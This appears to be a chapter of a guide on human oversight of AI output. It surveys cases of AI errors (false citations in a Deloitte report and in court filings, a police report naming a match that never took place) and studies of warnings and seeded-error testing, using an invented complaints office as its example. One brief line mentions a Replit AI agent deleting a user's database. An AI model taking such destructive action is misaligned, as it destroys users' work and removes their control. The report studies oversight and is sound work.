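| All three universities, low cost | A$396m + A$116m | A$512m | A$823m |

AI may not have produced these totals, since a person could have updated the costs and forgotten to update the sum. Either way, the proofreading missed the mistakes, and adding two numbers would have caught each one. Deloitte didn't answer The Guardian's questions, so little is publicly known about what other checks it made.

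Outsiders found the errors again, and the government told Deloitte to correct the study, as Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reports. The government also demanded a refund, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). By late November, Deloitte had still not paid, and the state suspended it from most government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Officials said the errors didn't change the modelling or the findings. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thought the government might need a new report or a full manual review. The government still plans to draw on the study's data, and its decision will affect staff and students at the three universities.

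Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI this time, but that doesn't correct a reference unless somebody looks it up.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people who represent themselves in court use AI to find earlier judgments that support their arguments. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a party relied on made-up AI output, usually a citation of a case that doesn't exist. It includes Mata v. Avianca, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT and cited fabricated cases.

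The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) covers only American decisions that involve a lawyer. It includes 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Courts already had a check on false citations, because lawyers sign their filings and are responsible for what they cite. Looking up a case in a legal database takes a minute or two, but a lawyer close to a deadline may skip it because the citation has a normal case name, court and date. The judge or the opposing lawyer then has to do the checking. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

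Lawyers who cite made-up cases in court filings can face heavy penalties. In one case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time the other side had spent dealing with the fabrications. The court also referred the lawyer to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that it find the lawyer incompetent to practise. ComplexDiscovery puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000. Courts imposed all but $5,250 of that in March, when a federal appeals court and a court in Oregon both imposed record penalties.

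A law firm may lose clients or have to repay fees. An innocent client can suffer too, because a judge who has found one false citation may doubt the rest of the argument. The opposing party pays its lawyer to search for cases that never existed, and recovers that money only if the court orders it, as it did in the Alabama referral.

Besides imposing larger penalties, some courts have changed their rules. UNC Law Library describes a new rule in one US state that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Legal database publishers have also had to decide how to display nonexistent cases.

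### The football match that never took place

Before Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, a local safety advisory group followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets. After strong public criticism, the group's chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider. The report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place.

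In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces, traces the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot. He learned this from someone he interviewed. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, apparently didn't know about the search and had told both Cooke and a parliamentary committee that the force hadn't used AI for the report. He later corrected this in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

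The force had a dedicated structure for checking intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match wasn't involved in preparing the report, yet the most senior level of the force approved it. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits existing beliefs, influenced the force's assessments of the fans. An extra match in England would have fitted easily into a report on their record. Anyone who looked up West Ham's fixtures for that date would have found the mistake.

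Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and doesn't attribute any of them to AI. For example, the report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, while Dutch police described one Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal. A ban on Copilot would have prevented only the false match. A person who checked each statement against its source could have caught the other errors too.

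Guildford apologised to MPs (The Guardian, *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error*, 2026). On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, according to UnHerd (2026). The force also suspended the AI tool, according to an AI-written summary on the OECD page *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026).

The advisory group made its decision about the fans on 16 October, so they had already lost their tickets when the false match appeared in the report of 24 October. These dates don't support the same summary's claim that the AI error caused the ban. The error still harmed the fans, because it went into the evidence the group meant to use when it reconsidered the ban.

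### A false report about a ship's cargo

In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as material for nuclear weapons. Unnamed sources told CNN that the report was false. According to their account, relayed in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, an analyst had used a chatbot to interpret information about the cargo, then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for intelligence reports.

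That second step probably made the error harder to notice, because the conclusion now looked like any other report. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, officials examined the underlying information just in time to stop the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. It isn't known whether anyone had verified the report earlier, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the cargo.

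Armed troops came close to boarding the ship, which would have endangered them and the crew, who had no part in any of this. One source thought the report had nearly started a war. The Pentagon didn't comment, and it is unclear what happened to the analyst or whether the military has changed its procedures. CNN's sources could be mistaken about details, so this account is weaker evidence than Cooke's letter or Deloitte's correspondence.

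### Who pays for a missed error

The consequences of a missed error fall on different people, and some are much easier to put right than others. In the complaints office, a reply that ignored the mould could have these effects:

| Who | What could happen | What can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker, as the user | She rewrites the reply and may get the blame | Extra time and a fair inquiry |
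| The association | It pays compensation and may face action for missing a legal deadline | Money and a better procedure |
| The tenant and her son | He gets ill, and she has to complain again | A repair prevents further harm but doesn't undo his illness |

Users often lose time to AI errors, and this loss seldom appears in the accounts. The Replit user who recovered his deleted database still lost about 100 hours of work. Hetzscholdt cites an estimate of $186 per employee per month for checking and redoing AI work. At that rate, an office of twelve would spend about $2,200 a month, but the real cost will vary a great deal with the work.

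Organisations have contracts and lawyers, so they can often get some of their money back. The Australian department could ask for a refund because it had paid for the report, but a refund did nothing for Crawford, who hadn't paid for anything. American courts can order a lawyer who cites made-up cases in a filing to pay the other side's costs, so the person who skipped the check pays for the mistake. A tenant has no such quick remedy unless the association offers compensation or she takes her complaint further.

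The office should therefore make sure that its £60 estimate of the average loss per error includes tenants' losses.

### What the cases leave out

The published cases are a poor sample of AI errors. An employer that catches a mistake before sending a letter has no reason to announce it, and few people report a mistake that did no harm. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had corrected some errors before delivering the report, but the public learned the details only of the errors they missed.

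False references are probably overrepresented among recorded AI errors. Anyone with a library catalogue can prove that a book doesn't exist, but only someone with the original letter can notice that a summary left out the mould. Omissions may do more damage in an office like this one and still rarely reach the news.

The court figures don't give an error rate either. Charlotin's database includes only decisions in cases where AI produced made-up content, plus some where a party alleged this without proof. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. The increase since 2024 is probably some mixture of more AI use, more careless use and judges who have learned what to look for.

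The cause of an error can also be uncertain. In Deloitte's first case, much of the evidence about how its staff used AI comes from Deloitte. West Midlands Police first denied using AI, then attributed the false match to Copilot. An organisation may prefer to blame software for a mistake its staff made, or to blame its staff so that it can keep using the software. The association can reduce this uncertainty in its own work by saving the original letter, the AI's output and the reviewer's changes whenever somebody finds a material error.

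## Telling users about limits and failures

Once the invented housing association knows what its AI gets wrong, it has to tell the caseworkers who check the drafts. A usable limitations notice has to identify which letters are risky and what to look for in them. Many AI products offer a single line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is true but applies equally to every letter, so it gives caseworkers no reason to read one more closely than another.

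### What a general warning achieves

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the best-known warning wording on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. For each case, they then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students with the warning switched 15.9% of the time, and those without it 15.3%.

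The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The students gave the advice only about half as much weight as people gave advice in earlier experiments, so a warning had little excess trust to reduce. The result is also imprecise, because the data fit any effect from halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether a warning helps people catch a clear error.

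In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Some also saw a permanent disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice. The disclaimer improved decisions about when to follow the AI for the logic questions but not for the jars. One possible reason is that people can check an argument against the question but have nothing to check a bean count against.

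A review of such studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. More specific information about where a system fails looks promising, though few studies have tested it. The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. In one experiment it describes, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. General caution won't tell a caseworker in the complaints office that page two of a letter mentions mould, so a notice has to get her to open the letter.

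### Describing where the AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested more specific information with 225 people. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some saw those answers plus a short note whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but 3 of 10 items from those groups.

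On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notes were more accurate than people working without AI. The difference was not significant on the satellite images, where people without AI were already right about 90% of the time. The notes did not produce a significant overall gain over the AI's answers alone in any task, so the evidence for them is modest. They helped most clearly with the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI, and adding the notes removed that loss.

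On the hotel reviews, the notes didn't help with the items they described. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known what to do once they learned the AI was probably wrong, since a fake review looks much like a real one. A notice therefore needs to pair each weakness with a check the user can carry out. Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping such descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures.

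### What goes into the notice

A full notice for the complaints office would have seven parts:

| Part | In the complaints office | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tasks | Drafting replies about repairs and appointments | The association's decision, within the provider's intended uses |
| Excluded tasks | Working out compensation and answering legal claims | The provider's terms, the law and local tests |
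| Conditions that lower quality | Long or handwritten letters | Local tests, with the provider's instructions as a starting point |
| Two or three failure examples | The missing mould, a misread date and a visit nobody booked | The error log |
| What to check and how | Find each hazard, request and date from the letter in the reply | The causes of past errors |
| What can happen without the check | A child stays in a room with mould | The error log and tenants' complaints |
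| Whom to tell | The duty manager for a hazard, a report button for the rest | The association's own procedures |

The provider's documents are the quickest place to start. They may include instructions for use and a *system card*, in which a developer describes how it tested an AI model and what weaknesses it found. The complaints software probably runs on another company's model, so the association may need documents from both companies. The system card covers only the model, but the software supplier should know what happens when a file fails to load or a letter is too long. The association should also ask the supplier which kinds of documents it tested the software on, and in which languages.

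Next, the association needs to run tests on its own letters. Suppose staff carefully compare 100 long letters and 100 short ones with their drafts, and find 12 material errors among the long letters and 2 among the short ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the association can add "long letters" to the notice. At five minutes per letter, the test takes about 17 hours. Staff could test handwritten letters the same way.

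The examples come from the error log, whose entries are real and local, so a caseworker can't dismiss them as something that happens elsewhere. But like the published cases, the log contains only errors that somebody noticed, which makes it a poor guide to how common each kind of error is. The association should use its tests to decide which conditions to list and the log to illustrate them.

### Why a benchmark score isn't enough

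A provider may offer a *benchmark* score, the model's result on a standard set of test questions. Printing that score on the notice doesn't replace local tests, because one average can hide large differences in accuracy. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people a card describing an AI system that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The system was right 78% of the time overall, but 90% of the time for photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. A user who knew only the average would trust the system too much on photographs with few lights.

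The average error rate also depends on the mix of cases. If a wet winter doubled the number of risky letters in the complaints office to 400 out of 1,000, the average would rise from 4% to 6% without any change to the AI. A benchmark has its own mix of cases, which is unlikely to match the office's.

A model's score also doesn't measure how people use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Tested alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. Those models are now old, but a newer model's score would still be weak evidence of how a hurried caseworker uses its drafts.

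A benchmark can still help the association choose between models, and a poor score on long documents would be a good reason to test long letters first.

### A notice for the complaints office

The association could replace "AI can make mistakes" with this notice of 120 words:

Staff can use the AI to draft replies about repairs and appointments, but should not use it for compensation or legal claims. About 1 draft in 25 has a serious mistake, and the risk is higher when the letter is long or handwritten. For example, a tenant's two-page letter was mostly about a leaking window, and the AI missed a sentence on page two about mould beside her son's bed. Its polite reply offered a visit in three weeks, and by then her son was in hospital. Before sending a reply, staff should read the whole letter, check that the reply covers each hazard, request and date, and look up every promise it makes.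 If the reply misses a hazard, they should call the duty manager immediately. They should report any other mistake with the "Wrong draft" button.

The heading is an instruction, so a caseworker who reads only the heading still learns the most important check. A fluent draft is particularly risky for the excluded tasks, because the AI can get sums wrong and a legal claim needs a lawyer. Preventing the software from drafting those letters would be safer still, because nobody would have to remember the rule.

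"1 draft in 25" is the office's overall error rate. A number is more informative than "sometimes", which one caseworker may take to mean once a day and another once a year. If the notice appears only on the 200 letters that the system flags as risky, it should give the error rate for those letters, about one in eight. The notice describes the risky letters as "long or handwritten" because a caseworker can see both at a glance. "Complex" would also be accurate, but she would have to read the letter to tell.

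The example describes an omission because omissions are hard to see on the screen and can do serious harm. It gives the cause (a detail deep in a long letter), the only sign (a polite reply to part of the letter) and the consequence. The consequence is included because a general warning such as "failure to check may result in harm" would not stand out from other office notices. A real association would use a real case, remove anything that identified the tenant, and mention the hospital only if it knew that this had happened.

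The instructions repeat the question on the review screen, so caseworkers have one procedure to learn. There are two ways to report an error because a missing hazard can't wait until somebody reads the day's reports. The notice doesn't explain how language models work because that wouldn't help with this letter. It also doesn't remind caseworkers that they are responsible for what they send, because they already know that and the reminder wouldn't help them find an error.

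A 120-word limit leaves room for one example. The misread date and the visit nobody booked can go in a longer version for training.

### When to tell people

The same information can reach a caseworker at four different times:

| Moment | What suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice on past letters, with two or three failure examples | She may forget it, and an update can make it wrong |
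| First use | Approved tasks, excluded tasks and whom to call | She wants to start work and may click past it |
| Beside the output | The short notice, or a warning about this letter | It becomes part of the background |
| Moment of action | One question about a specific danger | It interrupts her, so she will tolerate only a few |

Training can let people experience the failures before any tenant is involved. In a laboratory study, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still incompletely.

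Mozannar and colleagues used a similar idea in their traffic light study. In each lesson, a person judged an image, learned whether she and the AI had been right, and then read a description of that kind of image and how well the AI handled it. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong. People who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without them, with about 50 people in each group. Both groups had seen the card showing the AI's accuracy, so the card alone doesn't explain the gain.

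The lessons had no effect in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice knowledge questions with help from GPT-3.5, so it's hard to predict whether they would work on letters. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers supports telling people the pattern directly. When participants had to describe the AI's weak areas themselves, only half got them right, and the half who did performed significantly better afterwards.

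A general course in AI is probably a poor substitute for telling users where the AI fails. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken one, yet those who received some wrong advice still did clearly worse than the rest. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped a little.

The association could give each caseworker an hour to check ten old letters and their drafts, including some faulty drafts. She would then see what she had missed and check those letters again a week later. For an office of twelve, the first hour would cost £360 in staff time, as much as the association loses from six average errors.

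**First use** is a natural time to explain what the tool is for, but there is little direct evidence on what people remember from a welcome screen. A notice is probably more useful after an update that changes the AI's typical errors, when experienced caseworkers need it as much as new ones do.

A warning **beside the output** can depend on the letter the caseworker is reading. In the trial of behavioural nudges, physicians who saw an accuracy rating for each case and a benchmark figure did better than physicians who saw neither. The complaints screen could show "This letter is handwritten. Check the dates against the scan." This warning should not appear when the letter is typed.

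Just before sending a reply, the software could show the caseworker one question: "The letter mentions mould. Which sentence in your reply deals with it?" If a word search triggers this question for 40 letters a day, each of the twelve caseworkers will see it three or four times. If it appeared for all 1,000 letters, each would see it more than 80 times a day and would soon learn to click through it.

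Changing only the position of a general disclaimer may achieve very little. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. However, this was a school student's exploratory survey, and the question seems not to have measured influence well, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 given by people who saw one in small type.

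### Warnings from the model itself

A model can also include the caution in its answer, for example by starting with "I'm not sure". The wording strongly affects whether people accept the answer. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people could accept an AI system's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They accepted 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

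Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's expressions of uncertainty help people answer correctly. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers of their own. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

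This helps only if the cautious phrases appear mainly in wrong answers. They also can't help much with omissions, because a draft that leaves out the mould has no sentence about it where the model could add "I'm not sure".

Sources often help readers more than further explanation from the AI. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. But Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a source can also make a wrong answer seem more credible. In the complaints office, a link should therefore open the relevant passage of the tenant's letter, and the notice should say what to compare that passage with.

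The association also can't count on a model to keep adding warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from several companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These made up 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model tested and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included such a statement.

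The count excluded advice to see a doctor, and the researchers bypassed the chat apps, which may display a standing warning around the answer. All of these models have since been replaced, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The warnings also didn't match the danger well. Across all the years, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication.

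Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is, but they didn't measure whether disclaimers change what readers do. The studies of general warnings give little reason to expect that a disclaimer on every answer would help much. Adapting it to the case has better support. The association should put warnings in its own software, where a change of model can't remove them.

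### Design advice from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft advises designers to help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes, to make its errors easy to correct, and to tell users when its capabilities change. The notice for the complaints office follows the first recommendation by giving an error rate, "1 draft in 25". It also identifies which drafts are riskier, because a rate alone doesn't help a caseworker choose where to look.

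Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) recommends explaining a system's limits, especially where the stakes are high, and not implying that it works perfectly. PAIR expects that people who know a prediction could be wrong may trust that prediction less but use the product more in the long run, because they are less likely to be disappointed. It also advises designers to work out early which errors their system could make and how each would affect the user, and to plan manual controls and a way to reach a person when the system fails.

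The most important thing about a notice of the AI's limits is that users can act on it. A caseworker who learns that the AI often makes mistakes with handwritten letters can't act on that warning if she can't switch off the AI's draft or reach the duty manager.

### How a notice can fail

Caseworkers could stop paying attention to a notice that appears beside every draft, as people did with the permission prompts in Anthropic's test. The association can show the notice only on risky letters and replace its example every month or so with a recent one from the log. Fresh examples also show caseworkers that somebody reads the errors they report. The monthly interval is a guess, because the studies described here didn't test whether it is often enough.

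A notice can also make users distrust good output. Bo and colleagues found that their three interventions generally reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Suppose an alarming notice leads caseworkers to rewrite one in ten of the office's 960 good drafts each day, at ten minutes each. That would take 16 hours, almost as much time as the office has for checking the flagged letters. Giving the error rate helps here, because caseworkers who read "1 in 25" can see that 24 drafts in 25 contain no material error.

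Listing some errors may suggest that there are no others. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen notes on some items tended to rely more on the AI for items without a note. This made them more accurate, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. In an office, the same habit would be harmful if an update introduced an error that nobody had listed yet. The notice therefore asks caseworkers to read the whole letter even when it is short and typed. This check doesn't depend on the list, and it is better than adding "other errors may occur", which would bring back the general warning.

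An organisation can use a notice to shift the blame. A caseworker needs about two minutes to read a two-page letter, and more to compare it with the reply. If her target allows thirty seconds, she can't follow the notice, but after a mistake her manager can point out that the notice told her to check. Time pressure may also make wrong advice more damaging. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first estimates in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts follow the wrong advice more closely when it happened.

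The association should therefore time the checks in the notice before publishing it. If they take four minutes, it can allow four minutes, shorten the list or send fewer letters to each caseworker. A notice that nobody has time to follow may count against the organisation, because it proves that managers knew about the weakness.

Courts and tribunals haven't treated warnings as removing responsibility either. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

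### What to tell the tenant

The tenant doesn't need to know that long letters are risky or which button reports a wrong draft. She can't see the AI's summary or change the reply. But she knows things that the caseworker doesn't, such as whether the mould is spreading and whether anyone came on Tuesday. Her notice should help her use that knowledge, and it could go at the end of the reply:

> We used AI to help write this letter, and a caseworker checked it against yours. If we have missed or misunderstood anything, please call us and ask for a person to look again. Asking won't delay your repair. If anything in your home could be dangerous, call our emergency line now, even if you have an appointment.

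The first sentence has to be true. If the office checks only flagged letters, the other 800 replies a day need a different sentence, such as "We used AI to write this letter, and nobody has compared it with yours." If managers find that embarrassing to print, they should consider whether they are comfortable with the arrangement, because leaving the sentence out would let tenants believe that somebody read their letters.

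The promise about the repair matters because a tenant who has waited weeks for an appointment may fear losing it if she complains. The emergency line comes last so that it stands out. It applies even if the reply looks complete, because a tenant shouldn't have to work out whether the AI made a mistake before reporting a danger.

Some tenants will find it harder than others to question a letter. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, partly because they were more likely to see it as magical. It is still unknown whether they also rely on it more. The office should use plain words, offer the notice in the languages its tenants read, and give a phone number that a person answers.

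A notice at the end of a reply reaches only people who get a reply. Tenants whose letters the filter removes need the separate automatic message, and those whose letters wait in the wrong queue need to know when to expect an answer. The office could give that date and the emergency number when it acknowledges the letter, so that tenants who have heard nothing by then know something has gone wrong.

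## Testing whether reviews and notices work

The invented housing association now has review points, a better screen and a notice, but it has only assumed that its caseworkers catch 70% of the material errors in AI drafts. It has to test its own reviewers because catch rates vary too much between tasks for it to use a published figure. Most controlled studies of oversight also use artificial tasks and proxy measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

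### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors had to test whether human review works long before AI, because companies rely on people to check invoices and accounts. Auditors ask whether a check is well designed, whether it is in place and whether it operates as intended. An article on Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI, where a policy may require approval while the workflow makes approval practically automatic.

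| Question | Best evidence | How the complaints office could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Design: would the check catch errors if people followed it exactly? | Take a known faulty draft through the check, step by step | Caseworkers compare the draft with the summary, and neither mentions the mould |
| Implementation: does the check exist in daily work? | Look at the live screens, settings and targets | The procedure puts the letter beside the draft, but four of the twelve screens still show only a link |
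| Operation: does the check catch errors week after week? | Plant known errors and count the catches, or have someone repeat the check | Every screen shows the letter, but caseworkers press "Send" without reading it |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing financial controls, a check is well designed if it would prevent or detect material errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. The association should first assess whether its checks are well designed, since this takes an afternoon and a badly designed check will fail however hard the caseworkers try.

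The standard also ranks the ways an auditor can collect evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, reading their records and redoing the check. In the complaints office, the duty manager could redo the check by comparing 30 approved replies with the letters herself.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that tests under the EU's AI Act will range from checklists to experiments that measure whether overseers detect bad output and correct it properly. A checklist can cover much of how human review is designed and implemented, but only an experiment of this kind can show whether the review works in practice. Such experiments normally need people with research skills, though an office can run a simple version itself.

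### Why a log of approvals proves little

Verifying that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review works, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). If caseworkers sign off all 1,000 daily draft letters, the log will show 1,000 approvals whether or not they read them.

A count of corrections is more useful. Each day, 40 of the office's drafts, or 4%, contain material errors. If caseworkers correct only 0.5% of drafts, or five a day, they catch at most one in eight of those errors. They may catch fewer, because some corrections may only fix a misspelt name or a comma.

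The calculation depends on the 4% error rate, which has to come from a careful random sample, not from the caseworkers' corrections. If the sample had 12 errors in 300 drafts, the true rate could be from about 2% to 7%. But even at 2%, caseworkers who correct 0.5% of drafts would miss at least three out of four errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, also recommends comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often the system is wrong. This comparison can show that a review is failing, but it can't confirm that one works. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors must correct at least 2.8% of drafts, but they could also reach that figure by correcting only commas.

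### Planting known errors

To measure the catch rate directly, the office can use *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it places in the review queue and removes before they can do harm. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Choose realistic flaws.** Take old letters that staff have already answered, remove the tenants' details, and pair each letter with a draft that contains one material error of a kind in the error log. A second person confirms that the error is material and that the draft reads naturally.
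2. **Tell staff that tests occur.** Caseworkers should know that some drafts are tests and what the office will do with the results, but not which drafts or when.
3. **Stop seeded drafts from leaving the queue.** Attach them to test accounts, and have the software intercept "Send" and any repair order. Try this block before using it, and tell the duty manager when a caseworker escalates a test, so that no inspector sets out for an invented address.
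4. **Count the catches.** A catch means that the caseworker corrected the planted error or stopped the reply because of it. Changing a comma in the same draft doesn't count.

The planted flaws have to include omissions, which are harder to plant convincingly than false statements. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in research papers. The first set of errors was too easy, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In the complaints office, this would mean removing the sentence about mould from a draft without leaving a noticeable gap.

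Suppose the office plants five errors a day for two weeks. This barely changes how often caseworkers meet an error, since the drafts already contain 40 a day. They catch 35 of the 50, so the estimated catch rate is 70%. The uncertainty comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

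With p = 0.70 and n = 50, this gives 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%. Checking every draft is worthwhile only if caseworkers catch at least 62.5% of the errors, and that threshold falls inside the interval, so 50 seeded errors are too few to tell whether they do. If they caught 140 of 200, the interval would be about 63% to 76%, with its lower end just above the threshold.

The office should also break the result down by type of error. The 35 catches might be 23 of the 25 false dates and promises but only 12 of the 25 omissions. Even with such small numbers, a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, and the overall rate of 70% would hide it.

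A caseworker who rejected every draft would score 100%, so somebody also has to check a sample of caseworkers' changes to ordinary drafts. The whole test takes little time. Reviewing 50 extra drafts takes two and a half hours, and preparing them might take another twelve.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have used this method the longest. Real bombs are so rare that baggage screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them and no feedback. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the US aviation regulator would insert simulated threats into the normal flow of bag images at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. Cormier and Fobes expected threats at irregular intervals to work much better than threats on a fixed schedule.

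*Threat image projection* (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it by pressing a button, the system immediately tells her it was a projection, and she examines the bag again without it. If she reports something and there was no projection, staff inspect the bag. At many European airports, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

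Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. The screeners found 79% of those items, and those with higher TIP scores tended to do better. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise an average screener's detection rate from 79% to roughly 85%.

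Screeners found a larger share of the threats that software projected into X-ray images than of real items, so results from projected threats overstate how well screeners perform. One likely reason is that the projections don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag.

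The same problem affects tests of AI reviewers. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every system tested did worse on real mistakes in research papers than on contradictions that a language model had planted. The complaints office should therefore treat 70% as probably a little optimistic.

It is less clear whether TIP makes screeners better. The average hit rate at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, but screeners may just have become familiar with the images, and the study had no comparison group without TIP. Buser and colleagues also warn against dropping covert tests. A screener who sees threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection. The risk is smaller in the complaints office, where real errors would outnumber planted ones by eight to one.

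The airport data also give a reason not to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 projections per screener for a first rough comparison, and more if the score would have consequences for her. The number rose to 189 as hit rates approached 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from average ones. Fifty seeds shared among twelve caseworkers is about four each. A caseworker with a true catch rate of 70% would catch two or fewer of her four about a third of the time. The office should use the results to judge its screen, time limits and training, not to reprimand anyone.

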